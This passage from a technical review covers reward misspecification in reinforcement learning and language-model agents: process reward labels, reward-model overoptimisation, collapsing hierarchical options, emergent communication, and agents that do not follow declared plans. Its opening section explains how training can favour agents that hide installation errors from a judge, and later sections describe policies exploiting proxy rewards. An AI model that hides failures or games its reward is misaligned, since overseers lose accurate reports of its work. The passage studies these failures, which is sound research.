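| Hide errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, although hiding them is worse for the user. To prevent this, the judge would have to believe there is more than a 5/6 (about 83 per cent) chance that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated judgements, the agents switched between the two behaviours exactly where the theory predicted.

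Their example of overjustification involves installing NumPy, a Python library, with a command that prints nothing when it succeeds. With a success rate of one half, the ordinary installation has a true value of 3. A version that prints a long log is worth 2.5, because the user doesn't want to read it, and skipping the installation is worth 1. Training never makes the ordinary installation the agent's best choice, however likely the judge thinks it is that silence means success. If the judge puts that probability below 30 per cent, training favours the long log. Above 30 per cent, it favours skipping the installation, because the judge gives the agent credit for work it may have done silently.

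Lang and colleagues also tried accounting for the judge's beliefs when fitting the reward. In four cases where ordinary fitting led to the wrong policy, this produced the right one three times, though by their own analysis one of the three was luck. It failed in the fourth case because a successful CUDA installation left the same log with or without the command that discards errors, so comparing logs could reveal only the average value of the two routes. The method also requires the developer to know what the judge believes, which is rarely possible outside a small example.

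### Step labels made from final answers

People can judge the steps themselves, but this is slow and expensive. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions after removing unreliable ones. Many developers of process reward models therefore generate step labels automatically from final answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They cut off a solution after a given step, let a language model complete it eight times, and count how many completions reach the known answer. If six do, the step gets a "soft" label of 6/8 = 0.75. A "hard" label is 1 if at least one completion is right and 0 otherwise.

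Both labels measure the chance of success from a given step, which depends on the completing model as well as the step. Suppose a step contains a wrong multiplication, and the completing model corrects it three times out of four. The wrong step then gets a soft label of about 0.75, the same as a correct step in a problem that the model solves three times out of four.

Hard labels overrate wrong steps even more. If the model repairs the mistake only a quarter of the time, the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90 per cent. Hard labels can also underrate correct steps in difficult problems. If completions succeed only a tenth of the time, the chance that all eight fail and the correct step gets a 0 is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

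Chance also adds noise. With eight completions and a true success rate of 0.75, the soft label has a standard error of about 0.15. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) proposes training on the number of successes out of the number of trials, so that training accounts for how rough the estimate is. But even a perfect estimate would give a high score to a mistake that the completing model usually corrects. *SCAN* (2025) likewise attributes the mislabelling mainly to the completing model's limitations.

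Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels. They tested the resulting reward models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a model must do well on both to score highly. They also had each reward model choose the best of eight solutions to a problem and measured how often the chosen answer was correct.

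| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-eight accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

The ranking on ProcessBench is the reverse of the ranking by answer accuracy. The differences in answer accuracy are small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three at 66.2 per cent. The gaps on ProcessBench are much larger, which suggests that labels from completions train a model to predict success more than to find mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, which suggests that these models were partly scoring outcomes. As a remedy, they kept only solutions for which the completions and a language model judge placed the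 error at the same point. A reward model trained on the remaining 40 per cent or so of the data found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, target the repaired mistakes. A language model checks whether a later step in each successful completion explicitly corrects the step being examined. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. The researchers then train a reward model on the new labels and compare its predictions with them. Where the two differ by more than a set threshold, the prediction replaces the label, and training starts again. They repeat this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

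With 128,000 solutions, the average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 for ordinary labels to 44.3 after the check for corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. When the reward model chose the best of eight solutions, accuracy rose from 71.5 to 74.7 and then 75.9 per cent. The model trained on ordinary labels did worse than taking a single answer without selection, which scored 72.7, and the final version only matched majority voting, which scored 75.8.

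In one example from Xie and colleagues, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The ordinary reward model gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the two improved versions gave it 42.6 and 35.8. The check looks for explicit corrections, so a completion that works around a mistake without mentioning it could still count as a success. Replacing labels with predictions also assumes that the reward model is right more often than the label when the two disagree strongly. Xie and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and did not use the scores to train a policy. Training one would be a harder test, because the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's remaining errors.

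### Optimising against a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* provided the standard measurements of such exploitation in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of the human judge. Smaller proxy models learned from its comparisons, and the researchers tracked the gold score as they optimised against a proxy. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score followed

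choosing the best of n responses: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score first rises and then falls. Under the first formula, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

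Later studies found similar declines with other methods. Wang and colleagues report that direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, deteriorates as the policy moves away from its starting point, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used reward models to guide a search that repeatedly extends the most promising partial solutions. They measured how often at least one finished solution was correct. With one finished solution per problem, search guided by a process reward model beat unguided sampling by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. With 32, it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH. In searches guided by an outcome-trained model, 77 to 89 per cent of failures occurred because the model discarded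 every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. The measure favours unguided sampling, which never has to pick out the correct solution, but the discarded partial solutions show a real weakness in the scores.

A reward model's errors matter most among the highest-scoring responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reverses the ranking of the best responses in a mathematical model of training. Performance can then look acceptable while the policy stays close to its starting point, but it collapses as the policy moves further away. Training can still be effective if the reward model misjudges poor responses, as long as it ranks the best ones accurately. This is a problem for outcome reward models when the steps matter, because they give top scores to correct answers whether or not the reasoning is sound.

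More detailed feedback seems to help. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy learned from an expert model that gave both written feedback and scores. When the proxy learned only the scores, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Each update to the proxy fixed the problem, but the policy soon exploited the new version too. A proxy that also learned the written feedback was significantly harder to exploit.

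Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the improvement in true reward cannot exceed

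σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term comes from the limited number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Moving the policy further than the comparisons can support guarantees no more improvement and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. The square-root-of-log pattern explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the group's tests, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Improvement grows very slowly with more data. If p is ignored, doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons can support takes about a trillion comparisons.

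The gold model in these experiments scores the whole response, so more comparisons bring the proxy closer to everything the gold model rewards. If the judge sees only end results, more comparisons bring the proxy closer to f(y) but contain no information about g(z), however many are collected.

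## Options that shrink to single actions or take over the whole task

An outcome reward does not score how a hierarchical agent uses its hierarchy. Designers hope that the lower level will learn skills lasting many steps, such as crossing a room, but training on the reward alone often produces skills that last a single action or one skill that performs the whole task.

### Learning options from the task reward

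An option ω has a sub-policy, a stopping rule, and a starting set, which is the set of states in which the agent may begin the option. The stopping rule β(s, ω) is the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state s. When it ends, the upper level picks the next option.

Most earlier methods first looked for subgoals, then trained a sub-policy to reach each one. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to learn the sub-policies, the stopping rules and the upper-level policy together from the task reward alone. The designer sets only the number of options. Every option can start in any state, so there is no starting set to learn.

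To see how the stopping rule learns, let Q(s, ω) be the expected return from continuing with option ω in state s, and V(s) the expected return from letting the upper level choose afresh. An agent that arrives in s with ω running stops with probability β, so its expected return is

(1 − β)Q + βV = Q − βA, where A = Q − V

A is the advantage of continuing. Raising β slightly changes the expected return by −A times the increase. Adding up this effect over all the states and options gives the termination gradient:

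−Σ μ(s, ω) · ∂β(s, ω)/∂ϑ · A(s, ω)

Here ϑ denotes the parameters of the stopping rule, and μ(s, ω) measures how often the agent arrives in s while ω is running, with later arrivals discounted. Training makes stopping less likely where continuing is better than choosing again, and more likely where it is worse.

Bacon and colleagues tested the method on Four Rooms, a small grid of rooms joined by doorways. When they moved the goal after 1,000 attempts, agents with options recovered faster than two kinds of agent without them. The options were also most likely to stop near the doorways, where a person might divide up the task, although the reward had no term for doorways.

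### Why options shrink

Bacon and colleagues found that options tended to shrink during training on Atari video games. They expected this, because a policy that chooses a basic action at every step can earn the highest possible return in any Markov decision process, a task in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future. A high return therefore never requires long options.

The termination gradient also pushes options to become shorter. If the upper level always picks the option with the highest value, V(s) is the largest of the Q values, so A is never positive and training never makes stopping less likely. Suppose a state has two options, worth 0.80 and 0.70. If the agent arrives with the weaker one running, A is −0.10 and training makes stopping more likely. If it arrives with the better one running, A is 0 and the stopping rule doesn't change. Value estimates shift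 during training, so most options are sometimes valued below the best one, and running them at those times raises their chance of stopping.

Upper levels usually explore a little, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the upper level picks at random 10 per cent of the time, V falls to 0.795. The better option then has an advantage of 0.005 and the weaker one has an advantage of −0.095, so the push towards stopping the weaker option is 19 times as strong as the push towards continuing the better one.

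Stopping the weaker option raises the return, while stopping the better one normally makes no difference because the upper level chooses it again at once. Liu and Jing (2026) prove in *When Do Options Help?* that an agent stops at every step if its stopping rule continues an option only when Q is strictly greater than V and uses the same value estimates as the upper level.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) reports that the original option-critic's options lasted 1.5 steps on average in the paper's version of Four Rooms. The agent ended an option about 17 times per attempt, and more than half the time it chose the same option again.

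### One option for everything

At the other extreme, a single option sometimes runs throughout every attempt, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) report in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods. Both outcomes amount to ordinary reinforcement learning, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out. If every option lasts one step, the upper level makes a choice at every step, as a flat policy would, and if one option never ends, its sub-policy is the flat policy.

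*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes the takeover to unequal training. Only one option runs at a time, and in a given state only the option that currently looks best gets updated. That option improves further, so the upper level becomes even more likely to choose it. A small early lead can therefore grow even if another option would have become just as good with the same amount of training.

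### Charging for each stop

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinking by adding 0.01 to the advantage. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, justified this correction on the grounds that choosing an option takes computation. They penalised the agent by a deliberation cost η whenever an option ended, which changes the advantage A in the termination gradient to A + η. With η = 0.02 and a greedy upper level, the better option in the example above now has a margin of 0.02, so training makes it less likely to stop. The weaker option has a margin of −0.08 and still becomes more likely to stop. In general, training favours continuing with an option unless choosing again is better by more than η.

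Longer options spread the cost over more steps. If an option continues with the same probability κ at every step, its expected discounted duration is 1/(1 − γκ), and the average cost per step is

(1 − γκ)η

With κ = 0, the option lasts one step and the agent incurs the full penalty η at every step. With κ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the discounted duration is about 9.2 steps and the penalty per step is about 0.109η. The penalty per step keeps falling as κ approaches 1, so on its own it favours an option that never ends.

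Harb and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games. Without a deliberation cost, the probability of stopping quickly rose to 100 per cent. Raising η brought it down. In Amidar, where the player must cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the options then lasted for long stretches and ended at certain intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. A moderate cost also improved the final scores:

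| Deliberation cost η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

All four scores peak at 0.02, but the peak is less reliable than it looks. These agents counted only the immediate penalty for each stop. When Harb and colleagues also included the penalties for later stops, the scores varied erratically. In Asterix, the agent scored 700 with η at 0.01, 8,700 at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.03. On three of the four games, published scores for a flat agent were higher than any in the table, although the comparison is rough because the starting procedures differed.

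The right value of η also depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the advantages grow tenfold, and an η of 0.02 has the effect that 0.002 had before. In *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found no simple relation between η and performance on simulated walking robots, and suggested learning η instead of fixing it. Using η also did not guarantee a useful split between options. On the standard walking tasks, their agents used one of two options to gain momentum at the start and never returned to it. On a course with slippery blocks, the agent used one option to hop over clear ground and both to get past a block, so the split lasted better where the task had distinct parts.

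If the penalty η is too high, the agent keeps running an option after a better one becomes available. In the example, any η above 0.10 would favour continuing with the weaker option, even though switching would raise the return.

### Learning the cost from the gap between options

Ammoura and colleagues replace the fixed η with a cost that depends on the state and the running option. They could not simply train the cost to maximise the return. The agent's return is the task reward minus the costs it pays, so the best cost would always be zero. Instead, they fit the cost to a separate target:

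max{0, Q(s, ω) − the highest Q(s, ω′) among the other options}

The target is the value the agent would give up by switching to the best alternative. With options worth 0.80 and 0.70, it is 0.10 when the better option is running and 0 when the weaker one is. The termination gradient now contains the learned cost plus γA in place of A. If the learned cost matches its target and the upper level is greedy, this sum is 0.10 for the better option, which training makes less likely to stop, and −0.099 for the weaker option, which training makes more likely to stop. The new cost breaks the tie in favour of continuing without discouraging the agent from leaving an inferior option. Unlike a fixed η, it also scales with the rewards.

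In the Four Rooms test, Ammoura and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds. All the agents reached the goal in every test attempt, but they took routes of different lengths:

| Method | Average steps to goal | Average option length |
|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost, η = 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| Fixed cost, η = 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Cost based on option length | 68.7 | 27.3 |
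| Learned cost | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The cost based on option length, taken from an earlier method, is lower for ending an option that has already run for a long time. It produced by far the longest options and the longest routes, so a designer cannot judge options by their length alone. The learned cost gave the shortest routes, but its options still lasted only three steps. Ammoura and colleagues say the results do not show options specialising in meaningful skills.

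Another experiment used Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a goal. After 250 attempts, the goal was moved. Over the next ten attempts, agents with the learned cost succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a fixed cost and 15 per cent for the cost based on option length. Moving the goal lowers the value of the options that used to lead there, which reduces the cost of abandoning them. When the obstacles changed instead, the success rates over the first ten attempts were 100 per cent with the learned cost, 87 per cent with the fixed cost and 74 per cent with the cost based on option length.

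The results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points for the 52 per cent figure. The method also depends on accurate value estimates, which include the learned cost, and nobody has shown that the estimates and the cost converge together. Neither test included a flat agent, so the results show that the learned cost improves on other stopping costs, but not that the task needed options.

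### Changing the clock instead of the behaviour

Some hierarchies let the upper level directly control how long its actions last. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues, 2022) explains how discounting can then create a shortcut preference. Designers usually discount rewards at each level by the number of actions taken at that level, regardless of how long those actions took. If a catastrophe lies Δ basic steps ahead and the upper level takes k actions before it happens, the upper level discounts the penalty by γ^k instead of γ^Δ.

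Suppose the penalty is 100, the catastrophe is 50 steps away and the upper level discounts by γ = 0.95 once per action. If its actions last ten steps, it takes five of them, and the penalty counts as 100 × 0.95⁵, or about 77. If they last one step, it takes 50, and the penalty counts as about 8. Shortening the actions therefore removes nine tenths of the penalty without preventing the catastrophe. If the outcome is instead a reward of 100, the upper level has an incentive to lengthen its actions, because the same reward then counts for about ten times as much.

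Bortkiewicz and colleagues propose discounting by elapsed time at every level. The penalty then counts as about 8 no matter how the upper level divides the 50 steps. The option-critic already discounts every basic step, so its options shrink for the other reasons described above.

### When a collapsed hierarchy is a loss

Even a designer who wants only a high return may have reason to care if the options collapse. A flat policy can be just as good as a hierarchical one, but training may not find it. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze or push blocks. The best hierarchical agent had a manager that set a target position every ten steps and a worker that tried to reach it. This agent performed well, while flat agents made almost no progress.

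To find out why, the group trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow agent got 70 per cent of its training data from its own attempts and 30 per cent from the hierarchical agent's, and it learned from rewards summed over several steps, as the manager did. With three-step sums, it matched the hierarchical agent on three tasks and did slightly worse on the fourth. The flat policy could learn the tasks when another agent supplied good experience, which suggests that the hierarchy helped mainly with exploration.

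Nachum and colleagues then obtained similar exploration without a hierarchy, using two methods. The first switched at random between an agent trained on the task and one trained to reach random positions. The second switched among five agents, all trained on the task. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Keeping the same agent in control for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step.

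Options that shrink to single actions need not lower the return if the agent has already found a good solution, but if they shrink early, the agent may lose the sustained exploration that would have led it to one. Nachum and colleagues did not observe this shrinking, because their upper levels acted at fixed intervals. In their closest test, the manager set a new target at every step while gathering experience. The agent still made some progress, but longer intervals tended to work better on three of the four tasks.

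Liu and Jing give the opposite view more support. In Four Rooms, giving the option-critic more options improves its performance, which researchers had taken as evidence that long behaviours are useful. Liu and Jing repeated the test with a penalty for every step and forced one group of agents to end their options at every step. Long options did not cause the improvement, because going from one option to eight cut the average journey from 963 steps to 117 with learned stopping and to 122 with forced stopping.

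Liu and Jing trace it to a fault in the sub-policies. The standard settings multiply each advantage by 250 before updating the action preferences, so a single lucky result can push the probability of an action above 99.9 per cent. The sub-policy then almost never tries anything else. In one version of the task, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in 59 per cent of states. Adding options did not lower that figure, but the options failed in different states, so all eight were wrong together in only 4 per cent of states. When Liu and Jing made the sub-policy choose actions at random 10 per cent of the time during training, a single option needed only 36.5 steps. The original agent had been stuck in something close to a local optimum, and the extra options had hidden the problem.

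Their conclusion that learned stopping contributes nothing is slightly too strong. With the original reward and two options, agents that learned when to stop took 12 to 24 per cent fewer steps late in training than those forced to stop at every step, but with eight options they took 11 to 37 per cent more. Liu and Jing argue that the learned rule sometimes prevents the upper level from exploring, which matters more when there are more options to try.

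An agent can also lose other benefits of options while its return on one task stays the same. A designer may hope to reuse options on later tasks, which Nachum and colleagues did not test. Klissarov and colleagues also note in their survey that people can follow a robot's decisions more easily as "reach the stairs" than as a series of forces on its joints.

Switching sometimes has a practical drawback that the designer can include in the training objective. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applies the option-critic to a language model made of many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each word or word fragment. If the experts do not all fit in fast memory, repeatedly loading new ones takes time. Shen and Henderson treated each set of loaded experts as an option and used a deliberation cost to penalize changing it. In OpenAI's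 gpt-oss-20b, the share of positions in the text at which the set changed fell from over 50 per cent to below 5 per cent, while the model kept up to 90 per cent of its original accuracy. Keeping 16 of the 32 experts in each layer loaded would reduce the memory needed by about 37 per cent. Longer options therefore have a measurable benefit here, and the designer uses η to set how much accuracy to give up for them.

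## Subgoals, plans and messages that lose their meaning

In many hierarchies, the manager sends the worker a signal, such as a position to reach, instead of picking from a set of options. The designer expects that signal to have a specific meaning. But a reward for the finished task depends only on what the agent does, and many different ways of encoding the signal lead to the same actions.

Suppose a manager in a grid world sends one of four messages, which the designer has labelled north, south, east and west. Let μ(s) be the manager's message in state s, and let π(a | s, m) be the probability that the worker takes action a after message m. Now swap the labels by any one-to-one rule σ, so that the manager sends σ(μ(s)) and the worker responds to each message m as it used to respond to σ⁻¹(m). The worker acts exactly as before, because

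π(a | s, σ⁻¹(σ(μ(s)))) = π(a | s, μ(s))

The return is therefore also the same. There are 4! = 24 ways to match four messages to four directions, and only one agrees with the labels. A worker that sees enough of the state can also ignore the messages and earn the same return. The reward is the same for all these arrangements, but only the one that agrees with the labels lets a person read the messages or lets the designer pair the worker with another manager that uses the same labels.

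### Rewarding obedience

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) gave each command a meaning by attaching a reward to it. Under their principle of reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for obeying a command, even if the command was a mistake. If the lower level does something else, it gets nothing, even if it satisfies the manager's goal. A worker that responds to "north" by moving south now loses reward, so the 24 codes no longer earn the same reward.

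They tested the idea on a 32-by-32-square maze. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again and so on, and assigned a manager to each region at each level. A manager could tell the level below to move to the neighbouring region in one of the four directions, or to search for the goal within the current region. A manager updated its estimates only when all the levels below had carried out their orders, because otherwise it would have learned the value of "north" partly from trips that went elsewhere.

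The feudal system learned more slowly at first than ordinary Q-learning, a standard method without a hierarchy, because many of its early moves carried out no command. It then learned to reach the goal much faster, and the same pattern appeared after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. By then the system could travel between regions in ways the first goal had never required. The drawback is that the lower levels have to learn to carry out every command, useful or not. Dayan and Hinton also note that a lower level that knew the larger task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager, and rewarding only the result would encourage that shortcut.

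In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) applied the same principle to a team by rewarding the workers for achieving the manager's subgoals. The team performed substantially better than agents with a shared reward, which also rewards agents that contribute nothing. The result depended on giving the manager an adequate set of subgoals, so the designers had already supplied part of the subgoals' meaning.

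### Goals that name a direction

Designers cannot always list the commands in advance. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) let the manager develop its own goals and tested this mostly on Atari video games. The manager converts its observations into a vector s_t, a learned summary of the state at time t, and outputs a goal g_t, which is a direction in the space of such vectors.

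The whole system is differentiable, so the group could have trained it end to end on the game score, with gradients flowing from the worker's actions back into the manager's goals. They chose not to because this would make the goals "just internal latent variables of the model". Training would change each goal in whatever way improved the score of the worker's actions, and nothing would tie the goal to a place the agent should go.

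They trained the manager separately, with the update

Aₜ ∇cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)

Here c is the manager's horizon, set to 10 steps, and Aₜ is the return minus the manager's estimate of it. The cosine is 1 if the state moved in the direction of the goal, 0 if it moved at right angles to it and −1 if it moved the opposite way. The update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved if the return was better than expected, and away from it if the return was worse. The goal therefore comes to represent a direction of movement that tends to lead to high returns.

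The worker's training maximises

R + αRᴵ

where R is the return from the game and Rᴵ is the return from an extra reward for following the goals. At each step, this extra reward is the average cosine between the goals of the last ten steps and the state's movement since the manager set them. Dayan and Hinton had hidden the game's own reward from the lower levels, and Vezhnevets and colleagues kept it. Their worker can therefore still gain by disobeying, if that raises R by more than α times what it loses in Rᴵ.

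To test the design, the group trained a "non-feudal" version of the same network, in which the manager learned from the worker's gradients and the worker was rewarded only for the game score. It scored significantly lower than the full system. So did versions whose goals named absolute positions instead of directions, or whose manager learned by an ordinary policy gradient. A worker trained only to follow goals came second to the full system. The best α varied by game. Higher values clearly went with higher scores on Gravitar and Amidar, but on other games the best value could be below 1.

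Since meaningful goals raised the score, the non-feudal version looks more like a local optimum than a case in which the score did not depend on whether the goals had meaning. However, it differed from the full system in both its gradients and its missing reward, so the comparison does not show which of these lowered the score. The comparison also measured only scores, not what the goals meant. Better evidence on meaning comes from a test in which the group held one goal fixed for a whole game of Seaquest and watched the worker. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas, and one made it swim up for air. In Montezuma's Revenge, two learned goals corresponded roughly to a ladder and a key that other researchers had earlier chosen by hand as subgoals.

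As a further safeguard, the network multiplies the goal into the worker's action preferences without adding a constant term, so the worker can't simply replace the goal with a fixed input of its own. But if the manager sent the same goal at every step, the worker alone would still determine the actions.

### Subgoals within reach

A goal can also lose its meaning because the worker has no chance of reaching it. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) uses states as subgoals and gives the worker at most H actions to reach each one. If the manager asks for state A and the worker ends up in state B, the method records in the training data that the manager asked for B. The manager therefore learns as if the worker always succeeded, even while the worker still performs poorly. Dayan and Hinton left attempts where the worker disobeyed out of the manager's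 training, whereas Levy and colleagues rewrite the command to match what happened.

The rewritten data contain only subgoals that the worker reached. Suppose H is 5 and the manager sets a subgoal 20 steps away. The worker gets 5 steps closer, and the data record the point it reached as the subgoal. Nothing lowers the estimated value of choosing the distant point, so the manager could keep choosing it at every turn. The agent might arrive just as quickly, but the subgoal would only give the worker a direction, and the manager would no longer divide the route into parts.

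Levy and colleagues prevent this by testing some subgoals. If the current worker cannot reach a subgoal within H attempts, the method adds a penalized example to the manager's data (*Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning*, 2020). This produces a curriculum automatically, because the penalty for a difficult subgoal stops once the worker learns to reach it (*Curious Hierarchical Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

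Apart from the penalty, the reward at each of the upper levels was −1 until the agent reached that level's goal and 0 once it did. Each level therefore had its own target to reach, so the reward for the final goal did not have to give the subgoals their meaning on its own. In every task that Levy and colleagues tried, agents with three levels outperformed agents with two, and both outperformed agents with a single policy.

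### Messages without listeners

Agents in a team often develop a code of their own. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a game in which a sender and a receiver both see two photographs, such as a dog and a car. The sender knows which one is the target and sends a single symbol. If the receiver picks the target, both earn a reward, and they learn from nothing else. The photographs came from about 500 categories, but the agents played nearly as well when researchers replaced the photographs with random noise after training. The symbols probably encoded a comparison of simple visual properties of the two images, rather than categories such as dog or car. A comparison of brightness might need only two symbols.

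In that game the receiver at least used the messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means the messages change what another agent does. Lowe and colleagues found signalling with almost no listening, even though it would seem natural for agents to signal only if others listened.

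Their agents played simple games in pairs. In each round, the computer drew a new table of random payoffs, which both agents could see. Each agent sent one symbol, then both acted at once and each received its own payoff. The messages cost nothing, and training used only the payoffs. The researchers measured signalling by the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action, which is 0 if the message reveals nothing about the action. They also trained three altered versions. The results for games with four actions per agent were:

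| Training | Signalling | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 1.63 |
| Random symbols replace messages before the other agent sees them | 0.49 | 1.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.43 | 1.65 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.12 | 1.58 |

Signalling was almost as strong when messages could not reach the other agent, so it cannot have arisen because it was useful. Lowe and colleagues attribute it to each agent's action and message coming from the same internal layer, which had learned to separate situations by the action they required. Even an untrained message output therefore tended to vary with the action. When separate networks produced the actions and messages, most of the signalling disappeared. Payoffs stayed about the same throughout.

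Lowe and colleagues measured listening by giving the receiver each possible message in turn, with everything else in the round, including the payoffs, held fixed, and recording how its action probabilities changed. The causal influence of communication is the mutual information between message and action under these interventions. Suppose the sender uses two messages equally often, and the receiver chooses action A 90 per cent of the time after one and 10 per cent after the other. The mutual information is then about 0.37 nats, out of a possible 0.69. If the receiver's action probabilities are the same after both messages, it is 0.

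In the published figures, a message with no effect gets the minimum score, which is ln M instead of 0, where M is the number of possible messages. In games with two actions, the average score was 1.408 and the minimum was 1.386, with 89.3 per cent of games scoring within 2 per cent of the minimum. With four actions, the average was 1.797 and the minimum was 1.792, with 97.9 per cent of games in that range. With eight actions, the average and minimum both round to 2.303, and 99.9 per cent of games were in that range.

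Checking whether messages correlate with actions over many games would not be a reliable substitute. If a sender always announces its next move truthfully, the receiver's best reply still depends on the payoffs. Averaged over random payoffs, each reply follows each announcement equally often, so the correlation is zero even though the receiver relies on every message. Cutting off the channel after training can make useless messages look useful, because the network may fail only because the input is unfamiliar.

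The agents could gain little from each other's messages. A separate network trained to predict an agent's action was almost as accurate without that agent's message, because the payoffs already gave the same information. The agents' interests also partly conflicted. In a negotiation experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni discuss, agents trained on their own rewards made no meaningful use of the message channel, while agents that each received the sum of both rewards did. Lowe and colleagues therefore show that ignored messages can look meaningful, but not how often this happens in cooperative teams.

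When one agent has information that the other needs, training on results can produce real communication. Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, gave one agent a map of a building and had another search the building for three coloured objects in a set order. The shared reward covered finding objects, getting closer to them and saving time, but not the messages. The searcher found 63 or 70 per cent of the objects, depending on the form of the messages. It found 26 per cent without the other agent and 24 to 28 per cent with random messages. A single agent with the map also found 70 per cent. Some messages had a readable meaning, such as "the object is behind you".

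Agents may fail to learn to communicate even when they need to. In early trials, Patel and colleagues did not show the map-holder where the searcher was, and the pair learned no meaningful communication. The researchers suspect that working out the searcher's position from its camera images was too hard. Useful messages would presumably have raised the reward, so this failure is consistent with a local optimum.

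Messages can lose their meaning even when agents start from a human language. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents whose training kept their messages close to fluent English but did not tie the words to their usual meanings, so "dogs" could refer to cats. This is the same relabelling problem as with the compass directions.

### Plans that agents declare and do not follow

Language-model agents often write a plan before they act. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely three models followed their plans on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), Mind2Web and WebArena (using websites), and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software).

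Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it chose one action at a time with no declared plan. In the second, it picked a type of plan and wrote one, then went through the same step-by-step loop with the plan in view. In the third, a program ran the plan with a matching executor, for example one that handed each subgoal to a separate worker. A rule-based checker examined the second condition and counted a plan as followed if the agent completed every checkable step in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between. The percentages of plans followed were:

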